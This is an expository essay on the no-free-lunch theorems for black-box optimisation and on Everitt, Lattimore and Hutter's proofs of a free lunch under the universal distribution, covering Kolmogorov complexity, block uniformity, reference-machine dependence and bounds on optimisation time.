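# Free lunch for optimisation under the universal distribution

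## What do the no-free-lunch theorems say, and what is the universal distribution?

A no-free-lunch theorem in optimisation is a proof that all search methods perform equally well on average over some collection of problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known one in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, and people often cite it as a reason to think that no optimisation method can be good at everything. Their average gives every possible problem the same weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016, first published in 2014), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, instead used the universal distribution, which gives more weight to problems that a short computer program can generate. This distribution goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s.

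### The setting

Finite black-box optimisation is the problem of finding a maximum of an unknown function f from a finite set X to a finite set Y when one can only evaluate f at chosen points. Everitt and colleagues introduce it with the example of a laboratory that wants the drug mixture that gives patients the best chance of recovery. X is the set of mixtures the laboratory can make, Y is the set of outcomes it can record, and f links each mixture to its outcome. The laboratory has no formula for f, so it can learn f(x) only by making mixture x and testing it, and every test costs money.

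An optimiser is a rule that picks the next unvisited point of X from the points and values seen so far. The rule may ignore the values, for example by going through the mixtures in alphabetical order, or it may use them, as hill climbing does when it moves to the best neighbour of the current point. Forbidding a return to an old point loses no information, because without noise a second test only repeats the first. Many real algorithms do revisit points, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. Their definition includes simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms but excludes branch and bound, which uses the cost of partial solutions and so does not treat f as a black box.

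Left to run through the whole of X, an optimiser produces a list of values in the order in which it found them. A performance measure is any rule that turns such a list into a score. Nothing else about the run counts, so the computing time spent on choosing the next point lies outside the theory. The measure that matters most in what follows is optimisation time, the number of evaluations an optimiser makes up to and including the first that hits a maximum. (The formal definition in Everitt and colleagues waits for the largest value in Y, which comes to the same thing whenever f reaches that value.)

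Since nobody knows f in advance, comparing optimisers also requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible objective function before the first evaluation. An optimiser's expected performance is its average score over these functions, weighted by their probabilities. No free lunch (NFL) means that all optimisers have the same expected performance under a given prior. If some do better than others, there is a free lunch. The term is a little misleading, because the advantage may be tiny, and even the best optimiser may still need a very large number of evaluations.

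### The theorem for a uniform prior

The uniform prior gives each of the |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y the same probability, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. Wolpert and Macready proved that, under this prior, any two optimisers have the same probability of producing any given sequence of values after any given number of evaluations. Every performance measure depends only on that sequence, so it has the same expected value for both optimisers. Hill climbing, hill descending and picking points at random therefore take the same number of evaluations, on average, to find a maximum.

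The smallest interesting case shows why. There are three mixtures, and the outcome is 1 if a mixture works and 0 if it fails, so there are eight possible functions. One optimiser tests mixtures 1, 2 and 3 in order. A second, adaptive optimiser starts with mixture 2, then tests mixture 3 if mixture 2 failed or mixture 1 if mixture 2 worked, and tests the remaining mixture last.

| Outcomes of mixtures 1, 2, 3 | In order: values found | In order: time | Adaptive: values found | Adaptive: time |
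|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

(When no mixture works, all three tie for the maximum, so the time is 1.)

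The two optimisers differ a good deal on single functions. If only mixture 1 works, the fixed order tests it first and the adaptive rule tests it last. But across all the functions, each optimiser produces each of the eight possible lists exactly once, so the times in both columns add up to 12, an average of 1.5 evaluations per function.

Suppose the adaptive optimiser has just tested mixture 2, and it failed. Four functions are still possible, and mixtures 1 and 3 each work in two of them. The failure therefore gives no information about the other mixtures. Whichever one the optimiser tests next has an even chance of working, and so does the one after it, whatever the result of the test before. The optimiser can choose only the order of the tests, and because the results are independent and equally likely to be success or failure, that order cannot change the probability of any sequence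 of results.

Wolpert and Macready prove the general theorem in the same way, by induction on the number of evaluations. The induction works because summing over all functions removes any dependence between the values already found and those still to come. The result also covers optimisers that make random choices. They conclude from it that an optimiser that beats random search on some class of functions must do worse than random search on the rest. They chose the uniform prior for theoretical convenience, and the theorems should not be read as an argument for it, as Wolpert argued in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

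### The exact condition

The argument does not need a uniform prior. Suppose a laboratory gives each of three mixtures a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. Its prior is far from uniform, since the function on which all three work has probability 0.729 and the function on which all three fail has probability 0.001. The order of testing still makes no difference, because every untested mixture has the same chance of working, whatever the earlier results. So a person can have strong opinions about f and still have no reason to prefer one optimiser to another.

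Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, found exactly which priors make NFL hold. Their condition uses the histogram of a function, which records how many points take each value. For example, the function on which only mixture 1 works and the function on which only mixture 3 works share a histogram, because each has one 1 and two 0s. A prior is block uniform if it gives equal probability to any two functions that share a histogram. Igel and Toussaint proved that NFL holds for all performance measures if and only if the prior is block uniform. Matthew Streeter derived the same condition independently.

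Sorting the functions into groups by histogram shows why block uniformity is enough. Each group contains every rearrangement of each of its members, and Schumacher, Vose and Whitley had already shown that all optimisers have the same average performance over such a group. A block uniform prior only determines the total weight of each group, so all optimisers also have the same average performance overall.

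One pair of functions with equal histograms and unequal probabilities is enough to prove the converse. Suppose the laboratory knows that exactly one mixture works, and assigns probability 1/2 to mixture 1 and 1/4 each to mixtures 2 and 3. Testing in the order 1, 2, 3 produces the list 1, 0, 0 only if mixture 1 works, which has probability 1/2. Testing in the order 3, 2, 1 produces it only if mixture 3 works, which has probability 1/4. The two optimisers therefore have different expected scores under a performance measure that awards one point for the list 1, 0, 0 and nothing for any other. Igel and Toussaint use the same construction for any such pair of functions.

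That performance measure is contrived, but in the example the two orders also differ in expected optimisation time, which is 1.75 evaluations for the order 1, 2, 3 and 2.25 for the reverse order. An even prior over the three functions would give 2 for both. In general, the proof guarantees only that any prior that is not block uniform offers a free lunch under some performance measure, which may be contrived. Whether it offers one under optimisation time takes a separate argument.

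Block uniformity is also rare. A prior picked at random from all possible priors has it with probability zero. When the prior makes all the functions in a set equally likely, NFL requires the set to contain every rearrangement of its members. The eight functions in the table form 255 non-empty sets, of which only 15 meet this condition, by a formula that Igel and Toussaint quote from their earlier work. The share shrinks extremely fast as X grows. Igel and Toussaint caution that breaking the condition ensures only the possibility of what they call a "Free Appetizer".

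### Kolmogorov complexity

The universal distribution weights functions by the length of the programs that produce them. A one-line loop can print a string of 10,000 ones, but the shortest program that prints a string of 10,000 coin tosses is usually one that contains the whole string. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff came to it from induction, Kolmogorov from information and Chaitin from randomness.

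Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a universal computer, the reference machine, on which to measure it. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most an additive constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate this with a Java compiler written in LISP. Putting the compiler in front of the shortest Java program for a string gives a LISP program for the same string, longer only by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every string. The constant can be large, and for short strings it can dominate K. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the theory as being about how K grows as strings get longer, and consider it not very meaningful to say that a particular string has a complexity of exactly 57.

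Everitt and colleagues apply K to an objective function by writing the function as a list of its values, taking the points of X in order. K(f|X,Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs this list when given X and Y. Because the program is given the search space, a function does not count as complex merely for being defined on a large set.

If X is a set of 1,000 mixtures, each with outcome 0 or 1, the function that is 0 everywhere has a very short program, which prints a 0 for each point of X. The same program works if X grows to a million points. A program can print a table of 1,000 coin tosses by listing the values, which takes 1,000 bits plus a short print instruction, and most such tables have no program that is much shorter.

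Almost all functions are nearly incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2^1000 possible tables but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program outputs at most one table. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million has a program that saves more than 20. Bédard notes that side information, such as X and Y here, does not change the count because it does not create more short programs. A uniform prior therefore puts almost all of its probability on nearly incompressible functions.

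No program can compute K, and Bédard gives a short proof. If a routine could compute K, one could write a program that goes through all strings until it reaches one with a complexity above a billion bits, and prints it. Besides the routine, this program needs only about 60 bits to specify the number one billion, and a few instructions to connect the parts. If the threshold is high enough, the whole program is shorter than the threshold, yet it prints a string that no program that short can print. One can approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but in general one cannot know how close one has come.

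### The universal distribution

The universal distribution m is the prior

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f|X,Y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the probability of the function. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant function on 1,000 mixtures has a 50-bit program and that some random-looking table needs 1,000 bits. Then m makes the constant function 2^950 times as probable as the table, whereas the uniform prior gives both a probability of 2^(−1000). No function gets probability zero under m, since every function has at least the program that lists its values.

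Running the reference machine on random bits, each chosen by a coin flip, with X and Y as input gives almost the same distribution. Bédard describes this as the monkey at the typewriter, with a computer in place of the typewriter. A particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L), so the probability that the machine outputs f is the sum of these terms over all the programs that output f.

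The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the same flips could count towards several programs, and the sum could be infinite. The shortest program for f alone contributes 2^(−K(f|X,Y)), so the sum is at least that large. The coding theorem shows that all the other programs together raise it by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every f. So, up to a constant factor, m is the distribution one gets by choosing a program at random and taking the function it computes. Changing the reference machine also changes m by at most a constant factor.

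Everitt and colleagues propose m as the prior for someone who assumes only that some unknown program generated the objective function. They then ask whether all optimisers perform equally well under m, as Wolpert and Macready had asked for the uniform prior. They consider performance measures in general and optimisation time in particular. If optimisers do differ, they also ask how much the best can outperform random search as X grows.

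## Why is there a free lunch under the universal distribution, and what does it assume?

Block uniformity is the exact condition for NFL, so a proof of free lunch under the universal distribution only has to find two functions with the same histogram and different probabilities. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result…*, was the first to do this, with a counting argument. Take any function h, and let G be the number of functions that share its histogram. If h has a program of k bits, a Solomonoff prior gives it a probability of at least 2^(−k). NFL would require all G functions to have that same probability, and since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, G could be at most 2^k. NFL therefore fails whenever

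K(h) < log2 G.

For example, let X be the 65,536 numbers that 16 bits can encode, and let h be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. G is then the number of ways to choose which half of the points take the value 1, and log2 G is about 65,500. Streeter says a program for such a function is tens of bytes long, or a few hundred bits, so the condition easily holds.

Streeter admitted that this did not show that any algorithm beats random or exhaustive search, or that the performance measures involved were ones people would use. For random search, a simple argument partly fills the gap. Picking an unvisited point at random at every step is equivalent to drawing one optimiser at random from all the deterministic ones, so the expected score of random search is the average of theirs. If any two of their expected scores differ, at least one optimiser beats the average. But this argument does not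 show which optimiser does better, and the performance measure may still be contrived.

### The proof with needles

Everitt and colleagues wanted a condition that depends only on the size of X. Their proof (Theorem 15 in the paper) uses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. There are |X| of these functions, and they all have the same histogram.

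A short program can produce the function with its needle at the first point of X. Given X and Y, it prints a 1 and then a 0 for each remaining point. The program is c bits long, where c does not depend on the size of X.

Most other needle functions need longer programs, because there are too few short ones. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities 2^(−L) of all self-delimiting programs, where L is a program's length in bits, add up to at most 1. A program of at most log2|X| − 1 bits has a probability of at least 2/|X|, so there can be at most |X|/2 such programs. Each needle function needs its own program, so at least half of them have no program that short.

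When |X| is greater than 2^(c+1), log2|X| − 1 exceeds c. The first needle then has lower complexity than at least half of the others, and m gives it higher probability. So m is not block uniform, and there is a free lunch under some performance measure.

If c is 50 bits, the proof applies to search spaces of more than about 2.3 × 10^15 points. In a space of 2^60 points, at least half of the needles need 60 bits or more, so the first needle is at least 1,000 times as probable as each of them.

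The threshold is so high only because needle functions have few rearrangements. The odd-even function has more than 2^50 rearrangements once X has 54 points, so if it also has a 50-bit program, NFL already fails at that size by Streeter's count.

### An eight-point example

No program can compute m, but a simpler distribution shows how a search benefits when the needle is more likely to be at some points than others. Let X have eight points and one needle. With probability 1/2 the needle is at point 1, and otherwise it is equally likely to be at any of the eight points. The needle is therefore at point 1 with probability 9/16, and at each of the other points with probability 1/16.

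Searching forwards, from point 1 to point 8, finds the needle after 1 evaluation in the first case and after 4.5 on average in the second, or 2.75 overall. Searching backwards takes 8 evaluations in the first case and 4.5 on average in the second, or 6.25 overall. If all eight positions were equally likely, both would average 4.5. Random search averages 4.5 under either prior. Forward search therefore beats random search here on the average number of evaluations needed to find the needle, which is a measure people care about.

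Under both the stand-in and m, the probability of the first needle stays above a fixed level as X grows, while that of a typical needle shrinks towards zero. But the stand-in has only one favoured point, whereas m also favours the last and middle points of X because they have short descriptions. Backward search would therefore do better under m than in the example, and the choice of reference machine could determine which search direction does better.

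### Free lunch for optimisation time

Everitt and colleagues also prove that m offers a free lunch under optimisation time when X is large enough (Theorem 16). Their proof relies on finding a moment in the search when two unvisited points have different chances of being a maximum.

A point is incompressible if every program that outputs it, given X and Y, has at least log2|X| bits. At least half of the points in X are incompressible. Two optimisers begin by testing, in the same order, every point except the first point of X and k incompressible points, where k is small but at least 2. If any value so far was not 0, both test the remaining points in the same fixed order. If every value was 0, one optimiser tests the first point of X and then z, one of the remaining incompressible points, while the other tests z first. After these two tests, they again behave identically.

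The expected times therefore depend on which of the two points is more likely to be a maximum. (The function that is 0 everywhere makes no difference, because both optimisers hit a maximum on their first test.) The function with its needle at the first point is still possible, and its probability never falls below 2^(−c). A function with a maximum at z must be complex, because a short routine could read off an incompressible point from it. Each such function has a probability of at most a constant divided by |X|, and there are at most |Y|^(k+1) of them, so their total probability is at most

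constant × |Y|^(k+1) / |X|.

This goes to zero as X grows, so in a large enough space it is better to test the first point before z. The gain is at most one evaluation.

The proof does not quite establish the theorem as stated. According to the theorem, the required size of X depends only on the reference machine, but Everitt and colleagues write in the proof that the bound shrinks only "with growing search space (and fixed k and Y)". Even with k = 2, the size of X has to exceed the cube of |Y|, which is about 8 × 10^28 if the laboratory records its outcomes as 32-bit numbers.

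A different last step removes the dependence on Y. A random program produces a function, and a fixed routine then returns the function's first maximum that is not at the first point of X. Together they produce a random point, and by the coding theorem the probability that it is any given incompressible point is at most a constant divided by |X|. Summing over the k points gives a bound without |Y|. Everitt and colleagues do not use this argument, but it shows that their theorem holds as stated.

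### The case for the prior

Everitt and colleagues defend m on three grounds. The main one is that it needs only weak assumptions. They argue that a uniform prior on programs is natural once one accepts that a program generated f, and they find that premise reasonable because many people think the universe is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this is still an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate.

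For a single finite X, however, the premise excludes nothing, because every function on X has a program. The substantive assumption is that the program is chosen by coin flips. Streeter has better evidence that short programs deserve extra weight. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, might work on candidates of 500 bytes with scores of 4 bytes. A table of all the scores would take 2^4005 bits, more than any computer could hold, while the code that computes a score takes perhaps tens of megabytes. Functions that people optimise in software are therefore extremely compressible. This counts heavily against the uniform prior, though many priors other than m also favour compressible functions.

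Another reason for using m is that it moves probability away from random-looking functions without favouring any particular class of structured ones. Streeter illustrates what rejecting this shift would mean. Suppose a search has taken 1,000 samples from each of two regions of X, and the values average 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Under a block uniform prior, we would have to treat the difference as a coincidence and expect the same value on average from the next sample in either region.

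The last ground is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. If the first hundred values lie on a simple polynomial, most people expect the next one to lie on it too, and m also makes this likely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue similarly in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that someone who has only ever seen black ravens would find it absurd to think the next raven equally likely to be any colour.

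Everitt and colleagues also mention a more technical merit of m, called dominance. For every computable prior, there is a positive constant c such that m gives each function at least c times the probability that prior gives it. A person who adopts m therefore never rules out a function to which some computable prior gives positive probability, although c may be tiny.

### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert objects that arguments from algorithmic information theory simply use another prior, under which algorithms differ, and that this is "completely consistent with NFL". He was criticising a paper by Lattimore and Hutter on supervised learning, but the objection applies equally to search.

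Wolpert also proves an NFL theorem about priors. Averaged over all possible priors with equal weight, every optimiser has the same expected performance, so one that beats another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the rest. In the eight-point example, the prior that favours point 8 instead of point 1 swaps the two results, so backward search takes 2.75 evaluations and forward search takes 6.25. Wolpert concludes that showing the real world's prior is non-uniform does not, by itself, establish anything about which algorithm to use.

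This is logically correct, but it does not affect the theorems, which Everitt and colleagues prove only for m. The theorem about priors adds less than it seems to, because averaging over all priors with equal weight gives every function the same average probability, which brings back the uniform prior one level up. Anyone who rejects that prior because of the ravens can reject it here for the same reason. But answering Wolpert still requires a positive argument for m, since rejecting uniformity does not single it out.

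Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the world is "massively structured" and that everyone, including scientists, relies on a bias towards simplicity, which generally works. This argument appeals to past success, so it is itself inductive. They report the same charge of circularity against a principle that Tom Mitchell proposed for machine learning. They also claim that Solomonoff's method assumes only that there is some structure, of unspecified type. The role of the reference machine makes that claim hard to maintain.

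### Dependence on the reference machine

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. It examines Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. For any chosen environment, Hibbard builds a reference machine that gives it half of the weight. On this machine, the one-bit program 1 produces the chosen environment. A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 never halts. After n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary reference machine would, so every other environment needs a program n + 1 bits longer than on the ordinary machine.

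The same construction works for objective functions. Let the favourite be the function on eight points with its needle at point 8, and let n be 10. All other functions together get a weight of less than 0.001, against 0.5 for the favourite, so m gives the favourite a probability above 0.99. Backward search then takes just over one evaluation on average, and forward search takes almost eight. Changing the machine can alter expected optimisation times by at most a constant factor, but it can still reverse the ranking of two optimisers.

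A suitable machine can even restore NFL. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. They constructed a machine on which the opening bits of every program scramble the agent's actions, so every way of acting is equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime.

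The same trick works for search. Eight points have 40,320 rearrangements, so 16 bits are enough to name one. Suppose every program on a new machine begins with 16 bits that name a rearrangement, and the machine runs the rest of the program as before, then rearranges the output accordingly. Every function on eight points now has the same complexity as all its rearrangements, which makes m block uniform there. Theorem 15 still holds, because even the first needle now needs more than 16 bits, and eight points are too few for the theorem to apply. But for any search space fixed in advance, it is possible to choose a reference machine on which there is no free lunch.

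Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stationary distribution it required does not exist. Another idea is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This is a sensible choice, but it relies on knowledge of the world.

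Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that the choice of machine matters only at first. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that predictions from different machines converge as the observed sequence grows longer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this for the exact priors, which no one can compute, but argues that computable approximations to them do not always converge. Defenders who answer the objection about incomputability by appealing to approximations therefore cannot also rely on convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine.

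In optimisation the convergence reply is weaker still, because X is finite and the aim is to stop after as few evaluations as possible. The optimiser also learns only about the points it chooses to test. Leike and Hutter show that a prior can make AIXI assign such a high probability to a bad outcome if it leaves some arbitrary policy that it never tries anything else, and so never finds out that the prediction was wrong. The remedy is to add exploration, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends. A black-box optimiser cannot get stuck forever in this way, because it never revisits a point and X is finite, but a bad reference machine can still make it test the maximum last.

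Rathmanner and Hutter's more promising reply is to supply prior knowledge. If the reference machine received everything chemists know about drugs along with X and Y, its peculiarities would matter much less to the laboratory. But the advantage would then come largely from that knowledge, and the assumptions would no longer be weak.

### Does the prior support Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor. The theory appears to favour short programs when its priors are defined by feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine. But many other random sources yield the same class of priors, and with those sources the link between a program's length and its probability disappears. Dominance makes these priors good predictors, in the sense that their predictions eventually become correct for data from any computable source, and Sterkenburg sees no clear role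 left for simplicity. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), had already concluded that the suggested justification of the razor fails.

This criticism concerns the prediction of infinite sequences, where a predictor has unlimited time to recover from a poor start. Simplicity does matter in a finite search. The proof of Theorem 15 depends on the first needle having a shorter program than most of the others. But the proof assumes that functions with shorter programs are more probable, so the free lunch is not evidence for Occam's razor.

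## How large is the free lunch?

The two optimisers in the proof of Theorem 16 differ by at most one evaluation, which leaves open how much a very good optimiser could gain. Everitt and colleagues also proved that the gain is limited, because any optimiser's expected optimisation time under m grows in proportion to the size of X. They proved this first for computable optimisers and then, with a different argument, for all optimisers.

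### A simple function that defeats a given optimiser

Anyone who knows an optimiser's code can construct a function that makes it search for as long as possible. They run the optimiser, answer 0 to every evaluation, and note which point it evaluates last. They then set f to 1 at that point and 0 everywhere else. On f, the optimiser again receives only 0s until the last point, so it finds the maximum only at evaluation number |X|. For the adaptive optimiser in the three-mixture example, f is the function on which only mixture 1 works.

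These instructions amount to a short program, which consists of the optimiser's code and a fixed routine that feeds it zeros and writes down the result. The program receives X and Y as input, so its length does not depend on the size of X. If the optimiser takes 100 bits and the routine 50, the bad function has a complexity of at most 150 bits, and m gives it a probability of at least 2^(−150), in a small space or a huge one. Call this guaranteed probability c_a, where a is the optimiser. Since the search takes |X| evaluations with at least this probability,

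expected optimisation time ≥ c_a × |X|.

This is Corollary 19. It follows from the more general Theorem 18, which applies to any performance measure if a program can decide which of two lists of values is worse under it. Scores are non-negative, and higher scores are worse. A routine called FINDWORST runs the optimiser on every function from X to Y and outputs one with the worst score. This may take extremely long, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of a program. Every optimiser produces the same set of lists when run on all the functions, so each of them produces the worst possible list on some function. The expected score is therefore at least c_a times the worst possible score.

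If high scores are good, the same inequality guarantees every computable optimiser a fixed share of the best possible score. Everitt and colleagues point out that the guarantee also covers optimisers designed to do badly.

They adapted the technique from a result about running times. In *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, Li and Vitányi (1992) proved that any algorithm's average running time under m is of the same order as its longest running time on inputs of the same length. One of their examples is Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that takes on the order of n log n steps on average if all orderings of n items are equally likely, but n² steps at worst. The worst case is typically a list that is already sorted. Such a list is very simple, so m gives it a lot of weight, and the average under m is also of order n².

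Li and Vitányi also observed that the shorter the description of the worst inputs, the closer the average comes to the worst case. A programmer can respond by choosing a sorting algorithm with a better worst case, but this is not possible in black-box search because every optimiser needs |X| evaluations in the worst case.

### A bound for every optimiser

Corollary 19 has two gaps. The constant c_a shrinks as the optimiser's code gets longer, so the corollary does not rule out keeping search times down by using longer optimisers for larger spaces. It also does not apply to the best optimiser for m, which no computer can run because m is incomputable. Theorem 22 closes both gaps with needle-in-a-haystack functions.

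Suppose for the moment that the needle is equally likely to be at any point. Until it finds the needle, an optimiser sees only zeros, which rule out the points it has tested and give no other information. It therefore works through X in an order that it could have fixed in advance, and the needle is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The average time is

(1 + 2 + … + |X|) / |X| = (|X| + 1) / 2.

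This is a special case of a formula that Igel and Toussaint quote from their earlier work. If all functions with exactly n maxima are equally likely, every optimiser needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), (|X| + 1)/2 is also the lowest expected time that a randomised optimiser can guarantee wherever the needle is.

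A program for a needle function needs a fixed routine and the number of the point where the needle is, which takes about log2|X| bits. Suppose the routine takes 50 bits. In a space of 2^60 points, every needle function then has a program of at most 110 bits, so m gives it a probability of at least 2^(−110). There are 2^60 of these functions, so their total probability is at least 2^(−50). In a space of 2^70 points, the programs take up to 120 bits and the lower bound on each function's probability is about a thousand times smaller, but there are about a thousand times as many functions, so the total is still at least 2^(−50).

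So there is a constant c, which depends only on the reference machine, such that m gives every needle function a probability of at least c/|X|. That is c times its probability when all needle functions are equally likely. The needle functions therefore contribute at least c times the average calculated above, and the other functions can only add to it:

expected optimisation time ≥ c × (|X| + 1) / 2.

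No search takes more than |X| evaluations, so the expected time grows at most linearly with |X|. A different reference machine would change the constant c but not the linear growth.

### How large an advantage the bounds allow

Linear growth still leaves room for one optimiser to do much better than another. In the eight-point example, the needle was at point 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere. The same prior on larger spaces gives these average times:

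| Points in X | Searching forwards | Random search | Searching backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 1,024 | 256.75 | 512.5 | 768.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000.75 | 500,000.5 | 750,000.25 |

Backward search takes 2.3 times as long as forward search on eight points, and the ratio approaches 3 as X grows. Forward search is the best optimiser for this prior, because all points after the first are equally likely. So even the best optimiser searches about a quarter of the space on average.

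A similar limit holds under m. Random search never needs more than (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average, whatever the function, since extra maxima only make it quicker. No optimiser can get below c times that figure, so none can beat random search by a factor of more than 1/c. The proofs establish only that the advantage cannot keep growing with X. If c is 2^(−100), the bound permits an optimiser that is 10^30 times as fast as random search. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they write in their introduction that no computable algorithm can perform "much better than random".

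Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating Corollary 19, and mention that c_a is of the order of 2^(−100) for an optimiser with a 100-bit description. If c = 2^(−100) in Theorem 22, the lower bound is about 4 × 10^(−25) evaluations when X has a million points. Any search makes at least one evaluation, so the bound is informative only when X has more than 2^101 points.

But spaces of that size are common. If a laboratory can include or leave out each of 200 ingredients, it has 2^200 possible mixtures, and the bound is about 6 × 10^29 evaluations. At a billion evaluations per second, that many would take 20 trillion years.

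This average may come almost entirely from rare functions that take a very long time to optimise. Suppose that the needle functions have a total probability of 2^(−100) and that the optimiser finds the maximum of every other function at its first attempt. The average is still 6 × 10^29. But someone who drew a new function from this prior every nanosecond since the Big Bang would probably not have drawn a needle function. Hard functions could be much more probable under the true distribution, because the proof gives only a minimum for their probability. But expected optimisation time alone does not show how long a typical search under m takes.

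The bounds are also of little use for measures with a limited range, such as the probability of finding a maximum within k evaluations. For these, Theorem 18 guarantees only that every computable optimiser has at least a tiny chance of failure, which allows one optimiser to succeed 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. In the 1,024-point example, the free lunch under this prior is very large by such a measure: forward search finds the needle at its first evaluation with a probability of just over 1/2, and backward search with a probability of 1/2,048.

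### A free lunch does not make search easier

It would be natural to assume that search is hardest under the uniform prior, where no optimiser has an advantage. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the opposite is true in large spaces. Each new point has an even chance of being a 1, so any optimiser needs about two evaluations. The exact average is

2 − (|X| + 1) / 2^|X|,

which gives the 1.5 evaluations found earlier for three mixtures, 1.99 for ten, and never more than 2. Needle functions hardly matter here, since they are only 1,000 of the 2^1000 functions on 1,000 points. Under m they keep a constant share of the probability because they are simple.

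English (2000) had already made the point about random functions in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard in the Typical Function*. In a typical, nearly incompressible function, good values are as common as bad ones and as evenly spread. In a space of 2^32 points, a million random evaluations have a probability of only about 0.000045 of missing every point in the best 0.001 per cent. English also identified needle functions as the hardest to optimise, although they are the simplest non-constant functions.

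In *Optimisation and Bayesian Optimality*, Joyce (2016) put the same idea in terms of the best value found so far. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k samples is on average 1/(k + 1) away from the optimum, whatever the size of X. With 99 samples, the average gap is 1 per cent of the range.

Getting close to the best value is easier than reaching it. If the laboratory records its outcomes as 32-bit numbers, reaching the highest possible value takes about 4.3 billion evaluations on average under the uniform prior, provided X is much larger than that. For a fixed Y, this average does not keep growing with X under the uniform prior, but it does under m.

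Joyce also reports a result by Everitt that the size of the free lunch grows at most linearly with the prior's distance from block uniformity. This limits the difference between optimisers, but not how long they all take. The uniform priors on needle functions and on all functions are both exactly block uniform. Yet finding the maximum of a needle function requires searching half the space on average, while a function drawn from all those with outcomes of 0 and 1 takes about two evaluations. Joyce suggests that search is hardest at some intermediate degree of structure. Needle functions fit this description, since their structure makes them simple but doesn't help an optimiser find the maximum.

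The same functions are easy to predict. Someone who reads the values in order and always guesses 0 makes one mistake on any needle function, even if X has a trillion points. An optimiser gains nothing from knowing that almost every value is 0, because it has to find the exception. This helps to explain the conclusion of Everitt's earlier thesis, *Universal Induction and Optimisation* (2013), that universal induction does not work nearly as well in optimisation as in sequence prediction.

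### Priors that allow faster search

In 2014, Everitt and colleagues proposed future research to identify the minimal condition under which the expected time to find a maximum grows more slowly than X. Work on particular classes of functions gives some sufficient conditions.

One class consists of the OneMax functions. Let X be all strings of 200 bits, choose one of them as the hidden maximum, and let f(x) be the number of positions in which x agrees with it. An optimiser can start at any string and flip each bit in turn, keeping the flips that raise the score, which takes at most 201 evaluations. Better methods need fewer, and *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) gives the number as order n/log n for strings of n bits, even for optimisers with restricted memory.

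This space has 2^200 OneMax functions and the same number of needle functions. A program for either kind needs the 200 bits of the best string and a short routine, so typical members of the two classes have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. Yet if every position of the maximum is equally likely, finding it takes at most 201 evaluations for a OneMax function and about 2^199 on average for a needle function. No prior that depends on complexity alone can favour the OneMax class over the needle class by more than a constant factor. Everitt and colleagues accept that complexity is not enough to characterise the difficulty of optimisation and that a new criterion is needed.

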